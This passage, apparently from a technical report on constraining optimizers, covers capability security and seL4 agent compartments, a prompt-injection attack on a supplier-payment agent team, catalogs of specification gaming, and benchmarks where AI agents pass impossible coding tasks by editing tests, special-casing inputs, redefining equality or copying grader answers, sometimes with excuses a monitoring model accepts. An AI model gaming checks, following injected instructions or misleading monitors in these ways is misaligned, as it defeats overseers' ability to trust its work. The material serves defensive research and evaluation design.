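The reporting program can now pay suppliers. If two programs cooperate, it doesn't matter which one holds the take or grant right over the other. A designer should assume that two programs will cooperate if one optimizer writes both. If somebody else controls the payment program, the designer can use an equally fast algorithm to check whether the reporting program could obtain the right to pay suppliers without any current holder granting it.

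Information needs separate rules because it can move without any change in rights. If one program writes to a file that another reads, the first can send messages to the second. Bishop describes rules for tracing these paths. These rules become important when the programs are AI agents that may act on what they read.

### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass on the information it receives. Miller and Shapiro compare the problem to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The calculator's answers may be wrong, but if no wires come out of it, it can't send the buyer's figures back to the manufacturer.

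Capabilities can replace the wires. The manufacturer supplies only code, which contains no capabilities, and the customer starts the program and gives it every capability it will have. The overnight search can have the same role as the manufacturer. If it delivers only text, and the treasurer's own software starts the new program, she decides what the program can reach, no matter how much its code has changed. But if the search starts the program itself, it can also pass its own capabilities to the program.

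Lampson distinguished three kinds of leak. A program can write to storage that an outsider reads. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the customer's bill for the service. It can also use a *covert channel*, something nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer is. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

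The firm can't remove the payment program's legitimate channel, because the program has to send payments. If the program can choose the exact amounts, it can encode a number from 0 to 99 in the cents of each payment. Whether this matters depends on the excluded behavior B. The covert channel doesn't give the program a capability for another account, so a spending limit can still hold, but the program could use the channel to break a rule against revealing the firm's prices.

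### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

A capability system is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment. The environment's only connection to the outside was a program for fetching software packages, and that program had a flaw.

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small central part of an operating system, and has about 10,000 lines of code. It controls every access through capabilities. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two properties. *Integrity* puts an upper bound on what a program can write to, given its capabilities. *Authority confinement* puts an upper bound on how that authority can change. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the kernel's actual code as well as to a simplified design. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues,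 in *seL4*, later proved that the kernel also controls the flow of information.

These proofs apply to particular configurations and assume that the hardware works and the system starts up correctly. They don't cover *timing channels*, in which a program passes on information through how long something takes. They also don't show that the capabilities granted were the right ones. If the treasurer gives the payment program unrestricted use of the bank account, a correctly working kernel will still let the program empty it.

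### AI agents on seL4

Alhindi built a system in which each AI agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. The language model still chooses what to attempt, but an agent can call a tool function only through a capability, and the kernel blocks every other call. The kernel also attaches an identifying number to each call. The caller can't change this number, so an agent can't pose as another agent.

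Alhindi tested it with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent an office task and hides an attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The tests used banking and workplace-chat tasks and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. He compared an agent that held capabilities for every function with one that held capabilities only for the functions that the benchmark's reference solution used for the task, and ran each case three times. In a separate test, he replaced the model with hostile code that directly made the calls needed for the attack.

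| Result | Every function available | Only the task's functions available |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text: successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Hostile code: successful attacks | 248 of 249 | 67 of those 248 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |

Of the 358 injected-text attacks that succeeded with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call they needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the injected instruction that time. Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of these, the agent sent money to the attacker with the function it needed for paying a bill. A capability for that function doesn't restrict who receives the money.

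The restrictions may also have caused the model to complete fewer tasks. The model could still see every function, and a task could fail if the model tried to use one it didn't have access to. The drops were not statistically significant, but with only 37 different tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

Neither adversary was an optimizer. The kernel refuses a forbidden call whatever the program's reason for making it, so its refusals also apply to an optimizer that can change only the agent's code. The 7% figure can't be applied to an optimizer in the same way, because it depends on how often one model followed injected text. The hostile code, which is a closer comparison, still reached its goal in 27% of cases. An optimizer may find more ways to reach the goal, because it could try many combinations of the permitted functions, while the hostile code followed one plan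 for each goal.

An optimizer might also be able to change the tools, the kernel and the file that lists each agent's capabilities, which Alhindi assumes attackers cannot change. If it can edit that file, it can grant itself access the next time the system starts, so all three have to belong to F.

### A safe agent in an unsafe team

Alhindi also built a team of five agents that pays suppliers for a small fictional firm. One reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, and one makes them. The fifth, a coordinator, assigns the work and can change the bank's list of suppliers' accounts. No agent can both approve and make a payment.

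He checked the team against Meta's *Rule of Two*, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input (U), it has access to private data (P), or it can change something or send something out (C). The email agent had only U, and the other four had P and C, so each agent passed.

But the agents pass text to one another. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

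some agent in both R(U) and R(P) has property C.

The email agent sends text to the invoice agent, which passes it to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes to a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Untrusted text can therefore reach all four agents that have P and C. Alhindi's program found these paths before the team of agents ran, by reading the same specification that the kernel enforces.

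He then sent the team an email that appeared to come from a supplier. It contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. The attacker received no money during the test, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

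In the redesign, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a small program with no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and passes on nothing else. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent and no account changed. The runs alone are limited evidence, since an attack that worked 7% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing in all 40. The design is stronger evidence, because the untrusted text has no path to an agent if the extraction program works as intended.

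This repair suits a team that needs only a few facts from each email. If the team had to answer suppliers' questions, it would need the full text, so the designer would have to remove some of its other access instead. The analysis also requires a fixed team, so it would not cover an optimizer that creates new agents while the system runs.

### A payment object with a running total

In theory, a capability can be narrower than "send money." Miller and Shapiro describe small intermediary programs that hold a powerful capability and give others limited use of it. One such program forwards requests until its owner switches it off. The treasurer can use the same idea to bring her structural limit closer to the behavior she wants.

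For each invoice, her software creates a *payment object*. The object holds the capability for the bank account, the supplier's account number, a limit of $1,000 and a running total that starts at 0. The payment program receives a capability for this object and has no other way to pay. It can request an amount but can't choose the recipient. For each request, the object does the following:

1. It refuses the request if the amount is not positive.
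2. It refuses the request if the amount plus the running total is more than $1,000.
3. It adds the amount to the running total.
4. It sends the amount to the supplier's account.

If the program tries to split a $2,000 invoice into two payments, the object sends the first $1,000 and refuses the second, which a person has to approve. Waiting until the next day doesn't help because the total never resets, although waiting worked under all three versions of the payment rule. If the program shares its capability with another agent, both use the same object and the same total.

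The limit now holds for each invoice, whatever code the optimizer writes, but only if the object is correct. Suppose a programmer omits the first check and the bank ignores negative transfers. The payment program could request −$1,000, which would change the total to −$1,000, and then request $2,000. That would bring the total to $1,000, so the object would allow the payment. The object must also finish one request before starting another. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the second check before either changed the total.

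The program might also be able to obtain more objects. If it can add invoices to the ledger, it can enter the same purchase twice and receive two objects, each with its own limit. The software that creates the objects would then be a confused deputy. The treasurer can prevent this by letting only a person or a separate, frozen program add invoices.

Even a correct object can't verify that an invoice is genuine, that the goods arrived or that the account number belongs to the supplier. If Alhindi's coordinator had changed the account before the object was created, the object would have paid the attacker. It also can't detect that a supplier has split one large purchase into ten small invoices. These checks require information from outside the object, and often human judgment.

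### Choosing capabilities in advance

Fixing the recipient would have blocked the AgentDojo attacks that redirected a payment, but somebody would have had to identify the right recipient before the agent read the bill. Alhindi's restricted configuration also relied on advance knowledge, because he took each list of functions from a known solution, which he acknowledges is a best case. Someone who has to grant capabilities before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks might succeed.

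*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarize the open issues in one software project. It needs two read-only functions, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 functions, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but later tasks might involve repairing the code or working in another project.

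Designers often grant a system more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The alternative is to start with little access and ask a person to approve each addition. But Parkinson and colleagues also cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve almost everything may not notice a request they should refuse.

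They propose giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it obtain more for a limited time, within boundaries set by its owner. Additional access uses up a budget, and its price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − the share of the three properties already held).

It is 1.5 for an agent with one property and 3 for an agent with two. The system always refuses the third. It also keeps counting a property after the agent gives up the access that created it. An agent that has read untrusted email therefore can't obtain both private data and the ability to pay in the same session, even if it first gives up its access to the inbox.

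Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works. Like the bank's transfer fee, a price can discourage an optimizer from using a capability but doesn't prevent it from doing so. To check whether her constraint binds, the treasurer must consider every capability the program could obtain, including those it doesn't start with.

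## Using catalogs of specification gaming to build a list of tests

The treasurer found the routes around her rules by thinking hard about one program. Optimizers have surprised many other designers, and researchers' collections of these cases can suggest what else to look for. Most of the cases are examples of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the designer wanted.

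### The catalogs

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started the best-known list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 with 30 entries, mostly by merging shorter lists. Anyone can submit a case. Krakovna accepts it if the system met the stated objective through a clear hack, and leaves out behavior that was only poor or surprising. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported about 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from April 2024, has 62 entries, the latest from 2021.

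The other main collection covers evolutionary search. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for first-hand stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They sorted these into badly specified scores, exploited bugs, solutions better than anyone expected, and resemblances to living things. Only the first two groups are mainly gaming. Of the list's 62 entries, 14 cite this collection, so the two catalogs overlap.

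Both catalogs are now largely historical, with many examples involving simulated creatures, video games and robot arms. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the same behavior in language models and attribute it to information lost in scoring. An evaluator reduces everything people care about to a number, so very different behaviors can earn the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce.

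Their survey distinguishes four levels of exploitation:

- **Surface features:** a model pads its answers because raters tend to prefer long ones.
- **Reasoning:** it guesses the right answer and invents the steps.
- **The evaluator:** it writes text that sways an AI judge.
- **The environment:** it rewrites the tests or suppresses the error log.

Wang and colleagues describe optimizers as moving up these levels as they become more capable. The older cases don't fit that order well. A simple evolutionary program deleted the answer files for its own test years before language models could write useful code. A designer shouldn't assume that a weak optimizer will stay at the milder levels.

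### Twelve cases

The table sorts twelve cases by the route the optimizer took. Lehman and colleagues describe seven of them, and the other five come from Krakovna's list.

| Route | Case | Fixed part | What the designer wanted to exclude | What the optimizer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Program repair | A test that compares output with files of correct answers | Full marks for broken programs | A program deleted the answer files, and the test then gave full marks to it and its competitors |
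| Changed inputs | Robot hand | Human ratings based on a camera image | Approval without a grasp | The hand hovered between the camera and the object |
| Changed inputs | Digital organisms | A filter that removes mutants that replicate faster than their parents | Faster replication | The organisms stopped replicating during the test |
| Physical or simulator effect | Aircraft landing | A simulator that calculates the stress of braking | Landings that endanger the pilot | An enormous force overflowed the number format and counted as zero |
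| Physical or simulator effect | Disabled gripper | A gripper that can't open or close itself | Grasping a box | The arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open |
| Split step | Line-following robot | Three actions: left, right and forward | Reversing instead of following a curve | The robot backed up by alternating left and right turns |
| Split step | Robot arm | A main motor that a software bug had switched off | Nothing, since the bug was an accident | The arm repeatedly whipped its elbow around, and each swing turned the whole robot a little |
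| Component used for another purpose | Evolved radio | Ten transistors and a score for a steady signal | Circuits that don't generate the signal themselves | Wiring on the circuit board served as an antenna |
| Component used for another purpose | Ball-carrying robot | A score that requires the ball to stay off the floor | Walking without balancing the ball | The robot dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled along |
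| Literal reading of the score | Lego stacking | A reward for the height of the red block's bottom face | Reward without stacking | The robot flipped the block over |
| Literal reading of the score | Program repair | A limit on processor time | Programs that never finish | Programs slept forever, which used no processor time |
| Literal reading of the score | Program repair | A test that the output is in sorted order | Programs that don't sort | A program always returned an empty list |

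The classes overlap. The evolved radio also depended on a physical effect, and the gripper served partly as a lever. Several cases of changed inputs closely resemble the input tampering that Everitt and colleagues studied.

Both catalogs contain few cases of an optimizer splitting a forbidden step. Most of the researchers whose systems are listed wrote a score and banned no actions, so their systems had few forbidden steps to split. The low count therefore doesn't show that optimizers seldom do this, and the catalogs are least useful for the payment program's problem.

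Some cases don't fit any of the five classes. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers changed which foods were poisonous in every generation, so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. But food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever it had last been rewarded for, and the best networks ignored the food almost completely. In an entry on Krakovna's list, an image classifier worked out the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. In both cases the test itself revealed the answers, so this kind of clue needs its own class.

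### A filter that organisms evolved to pass

The researcher Charles Ofria was using the digital organisms to study how programs that copy themselves evolve to tolerate harmful mutations. An organism could copy itself faster by performing certain tasks. To keep that from confusing his results, Ofria paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

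Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so the filter measured a rate of zero and let them through.

He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

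Repeating the test would have been an obvious next patch. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But one that performs it a tenth of the time would pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and would still sometimes copy itself faster. More testing would therefore have favored organisms that used the trick less often.

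Ofria's last fix worked. He tracked copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and removed any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. This filter measured the unwanted behavior where it occurred, instead of measuring how organisms behaved in a test as the earlier filters had.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Layzell wanted a circuit without capacitors because large ones are hard to fit on a chip. He supplied ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and used an evolutionary search to find ways to connect them. A computer built each design on the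 real board and measured its output.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early trials gave the search nothing to work with. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output and f its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, f_target is 25 kilohertz, and k is a constant. A steady signal at the target frequency gets the most from the second part. Below 60 hertz a circuit earned only a. This cutoff kept the 50-hertz hum of the British power supply from passing for oscillation, so the experimenters had foreseen one outside signal and excluded it.

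Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The radio signal scored well because it was steady over the two milliseconds that the 20 readings took, and the formula doesn't take into account where a signal comes from.

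The circuits had no radio parts. The copper tracks on the board served as the antenna, and an open switch provided the very high resistance a receiver needs at its input. The designer's parts list had ten items, but the search could also use the switches, the board and whatever else was in the room. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

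In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit performed worse when he switched off parts of the chip that had no connection to it. An inventory of what an optimizer can use should therefore include parts that seem to do nothing.

### Six questions for a frozen constraint

Each kind of route suggests a question to ask about a new constraint. Suppose a factory has four electric furnaces, each of which draws 40 kilowatts (kW) while heating a batch. The wiring can safely carry 100 kW, so at most two furnaces should heat at once. Every evening a scheduling program writes a timetable for the night. A frozen safety check adds up the planned power at the start of each quarter hour and rejects the timetable if any total exceeds 100 kW. An evolutionary search rewrites the scheduling program and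 keeps the versions that finish more batches by morning. The search can't edit the check or the limit.

| Route | Question | What the factory's engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Can the system alter, delete or delay anything the check reads? | The scheduler itself enters the power of each batch. If it enters 30 kW instead of 40, three furnaces add up to 90 kW on paper and draw 120 kW. |
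| Physical or simulator effect | What does the check's model of the world leave out? | A cold furnace draws 60 kW for its first five minutes. Two that start together draw 120 kW. |
| Split step | Can several permitted steps add up to the forbidden one? | The check examines each timetable separately. Two timetables for the same night, at 80 kW each, draw 160 kW. |
| Component used for another purpose | What else can each permitted part do? | The check ignores the "keep warm" setting, which draws 15 kW and can slowly finish a batch. Two furnaces heating and two keeping warm draw 110 kW. |
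| Literal reading of the score | What is the worst design that would still pass? | Three ten-minute batches that run from 2:02 to 2:12 draw 120 kW, but the check looks only at 2:00 and 2:15. |
| Clue in the test | Can the system tell a test from real operation? | No route found. The furnaces follow the same list of fixed times that the check approved. |

For each route, the engineer should write a timetable that uses it and run the check on that timetable. If the check accepts it, the route works. The bad timetables are worth keeping so the engineer can recheck them whenever the scheduler gains a new option.

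Each of the five gaps in the table can be repaired separately, for example by taking the power figures from a file that the scheduler can't edit. But these repairs wouldn't cover an air compressor that somebody later connects to the same wiring. A circuit breaker on the main cable would, because it responds to the actual current in the wiring. Like Ofria's last filter, it measures what the designer cares about. The breaker may ruin a batch when it trips, so the check on paper is still useful.

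The engineer could also use the search to test the check, by rewarding the highest real power draw among the timetables that pass. For language models, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend training "hacker models" to find exploits that nobody has listed. A search like this can find only exploits that rely on effects its simulator includes. If the simulator leaves out the surge from a cold furnace, the search will miss timetables that exploit it. Likewise, a simulation of Layzell's circuits that left out the laboratory's computers would contain no radio signal for the circuits to pick up.

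### How much the catalogs prove

A single well-documented case proves that a particular freeze failed to constrain an optimizer. The catalogs contain dozens of cases, from many laboratories and several kinds of optimizer, so a designer can't dismiss the problem as theoretical. The catalogs can't be used to work out how often it happens, because nobody recorded how many systems the contributors had built. The 62 entries would be about 6% of 1,000 experiments, but only about 0.006% of a million.

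The editors also chose striking cases. Lehman and colleagues call their collection "greatest hits." Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, describe a contest that offered rewards for examples of AI agents misbehaving and looked for ones that would impress a general audience. The contest received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. Some winning prompts contained hints that nudged the agent toward the behavior. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence for claims about AI misbehavior, recommends that researchers list two to five other explanations for the behavior, such as role-play, confusion or following instructions, but a one-line catalog entry seldom has room for them.

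The catalogs mostly mention constraints that held only when earlier ones had failed, because people don't submit stories about limits that worked the first time. Shuffling the order of food and poison fixed one such failure, and the program-repair researchers eventually blocked all of their program's tricks. In another project, a search for stable arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found a different violation of physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

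Many entries involve ordinary bugs. One describes a language model that produced obscene text because a programming error had reversed the sign of its reward. The model did what its training rewarded, and it had no constraint to get around. Critics sometimes dismiss the simulator cases because the real world has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the underlying problem is a false assumption, and that real systems contain those too. A traffic-control program, for example, might rely on road infrastructure whose software has security holes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a newer collection of such cases, separates flawed rewards from flawed environments but calls the boundary fuzzy. The distinction helps a designer decide what to repair. It matters less for judging whether a constraint holds, because an optimizer can also get around a constraint by exploiting a bug.

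Whether a case counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground. Its designers thought this was impossible, but the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. They were delighted, because they wanted as many ways of walking as possible. If they had set the condition to keep the robot still, the same gait would have been a failure. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome new solution.

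Stories also change as people retell them. Krakovna's list describes Eurisko's winning fleets as full of stationary, defenseless ships, which doesn't match Lenat's own account. The entry on the evolved radio omits the ten runs that produced oscillators. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the same search would have evolved an oscillating circuit in simulation. Bird and Layzell report no such run, and when they simulated circuits that oscillated on the real board, the simulations didn't oscillate. A designer who plans to rely on a case should read the original account.

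Some newer collections also record how many cases were tested. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told AI agents to look for ways to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks, or 18%, could be passed this way, and they also kept the honest solutions and failed attempts. Because the agents were told to cheat, the 18% measures how many checks were weak, not how often agents cheat on their own. The other 1,529 checks may also have weaknesses that these agents missed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often models cheat on their own in eight fixed settings, five of which involve no coding.

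A list of known failures can be a useful test without being a fair sample, so people who defend such lists can accept most of these criticisms. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) turns known weaknesses in tests of AI agents into a checklist for people who design new ones. Working through such a list takes little effort, and any weakness it reveals is real.

Wang and colleagues warn that developers who tune their defenses to past exploits may miss new ones. This is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of safety, but the checklist is still useful. The factory's engineer could answer its six questions in an afternoon, and the answers revealed five routes around the check. If they had revealed none, the engineer would have learned only that the check withstands tricks other optimizers have already found.

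## Protecting the tests: experiments with AI agents on fixed tasks

The catalogs list ways optimizers have gotten around constraints, but not how often they do so. Researchers can measure the frequency by giving many AI agents the same tasks. In the experiments below, the agents write code or use software tools but don't modify themselves. The frozen part is usually a set of tests, the search space is everything the agent can write or do, and the excluded behavior is passing the tests without doing the task.

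### Tests that contradict the task

When a program passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether the agent solved the problem or exploited the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by using tests that no correct program can pass. They took 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bug fixes from SWE-bench, two standard collections of coding tasks. A language model then altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task. Each agent was told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop if it found a faulty test, so it could pass only by violating its instructions.

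Suppose the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and a test requires an output of 4 when the input is 2. In the *one-off* version of the benchmark, the test requires 5. In the *conflicting* version, one check requires 4 and another requires 5. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original fix or the unchanged program could pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting bug fixes, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Agents committed far fewer violations on the algorithm problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

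These figures measure disobedience, which does not always involve deception. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed a bug correctly, found that a test was wrong, and reversed the faulty check despite instructions not to touch the tests. It reported the change in its summary, and many users would have been happy with the result. The figures also come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often the same models violate instructions in ordinary work.

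### Four ways to pass

Zhong and colleagues sorted the violations into four classes. Only one of them changes the test files.

| Class | What it could look like in the doubling example | Changes the test file? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | The agent changes the expected 5 back to 4 | Yes |
| Special-casing | The function returns 5 whenever the input is 2 | No |
| Keeping extra state | The function returns 4 on the first call and 5 on the second | No |
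| Redefining comparison | The function returns an object that counts as equal to any number | No |

No mathematical function gives both 4 and 5 for the same input, so a synthesizer that treats programs as functions would report the conflicting version as unrealizable. A Python program can still pass it by remembering earlier calls or by defining what "equal" means for its own objects.

One task's test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 first submitted correct solutions, noted that the test contradicted itself, and did not edit the test. After five failures, it passed by wrapping the value in an object that counts as equal to any text.

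In another run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that expected two different results from identical inputs. It wrote in its reasoning that, since it couldn't modify the tests, it needed to adjust the program instead. The ban on editing thus led it to a different kind of violation, adding a counter so that the second call would return a different answer.

The mix of classes differed greatly between models from different developers. On the conflicting bug fixes, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four classes in more than 14% of their passes, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. A language model sorted the passes into classes, so these percentages are approximate.

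### Editable, read-only and hidden tests

The mix matters because write protection removes only one of the four classes. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the bug-fixing tasks. Agents could edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all. In the read-only condition, they restored the original tests before scoring, so an agent's edits to the tests did not affect its score.

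| Access to the tests | Routes that remain | Passes on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | All four classes | 54% for GPT-5 and 50% for Opus 4.1 (conflicting version) | High |
| Read only | Special-casing, extra state, redefined comparison | Much lower for Opus 4.1; other violations remain | High |
| Hidden | Mainly guesses that suit many possible tests | Near zero | Lower |

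The class shares roughly show how much read-only access could help each model. If GPT-5 used each of the three other classes in more than 14% of its passes, together they accounted for more than 42% of the total. The table is based on the assumptions that each pass belongs to one class and that a model that can't edit the tests doesn't switch to another method.

| Model | Passes with editable tests | Share made by editing tests | Estimated passes without those edits |
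|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | Less than 58% | More than 22% |
| o3 | 49% | Less than 58% | More than 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | More than 79% | Less than 11% |

These estimates agree with the measured pattern, in which read-only access worked particularly well on Opus 4.1. The assumption about switching is optimistic, because a model may look for another method when it can't edit a test, as Sonnet 3.7's counter shows. The true figure for Opus 4.1 could therefore be higher than the estimate.

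Hiding the tests works against more classes because a program can't easily special-case a check that its author has never seen. The few remaining passes mostly came from solutions written to accommodate unexpected tests. Honest performance probably dropped because bug reports leave out details that programmers often learn from the tests, such as the exact wording of an error message.

A designer could also show the agent some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of individual features and hid tests that combined those features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. Gaps can also occur without such tricks, because a program's features may work individually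 but fail when combined.

### Changing what the agent prefers

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions while leaving the tests editable. In a loose version, they told the agent to implement the function and not to modify the tests. In the strictest version, they also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code just to pass. The main results above used the strict instructions. In a separate experiment, they gave agents a way to end the task by asking for human help.

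| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict instructions | Algorithm problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% | Not given |
| Loose to strict instructions | Bug fixes | 66% to 54% | Not given | 55% to 50% |
| Adding an option to stop and ask a human | Bug fixes | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | Much smaller drop |

The instructions and the stop option affect only which available action the agent chooses, like the bank's fee in the payment example. The agent can still edit the tests, special-case an input or redefine how values are compared, and any of these would still pass the tests.

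The stop option probably worked well because it let agents end the task honestly. Without it, an agent that submitted a correct program and explained the faulty test would be told that its submission had failed and sent back to work. Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of just one, raised violations on the conflicting bug fixes from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. It also raised legitimate passes on the original bug fixes from 80% to 83%.

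Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's violations on the algorithm problems but prevented fewer than a fifth of them on the bug fixes. A designer who tested the instructions only on the easier algorithm problems would have greatly overestimated how well they work on the bug fixes.

Newer models still show this variation. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers another set of impossible coding problems, on which an instruction against exploiting the tests reduced violations from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, violations with the instruction fell from 13.3% to 3.8% for Mythos Preview but rose from 24.0% to 31.6% for Opus 4.6. The rise may be due to chance, but it doesn't support relying on the instruction.

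A designer might instead ask a second model to look for violations. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, two Claude models detected 86–89% of the violations on algorithm problems but only 42–65% on bug fixes. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also found a model judge very effective in clear cases on LiveCodeBench problems. In harder cases, the agent can give a plausible excuse. One task was to stop using outdated option names, but the agent gave them priority because the faulty test required it. The agent described this as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

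### Hardening the whole environment

Impossible tasks leave open what agents do when an honest solution exists. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged files. Each kind of task has six steps, and an agent may have to do several in a row. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Software records every command and file access and looks for six classes of exploit:

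- using answers left in nearby files
- tampering with the grader
- faking or skipping a step
- exploiting the way the grader reads an answer
- tailoring a solution to the visible checks
- disrupting the grading

In one run, o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. The model listed the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied them in two calls. Its answer was correct, but the benchmark recorded an exploit. A designer who wants to know whether the model can search a log would object to this shortcut, though some people would call it efficient work because nobody had told the model not to open the file.

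Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's training after the base model consisted of reinforcement learning, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

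Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways, first separately and then together.

| Measure | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grading scripts and extra files sit beside the task, as in many public benchmarks | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | File names vary, or a code has to carry through every step | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results | 4.4% |
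| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs elsewhere, its files are write-protected, and it rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

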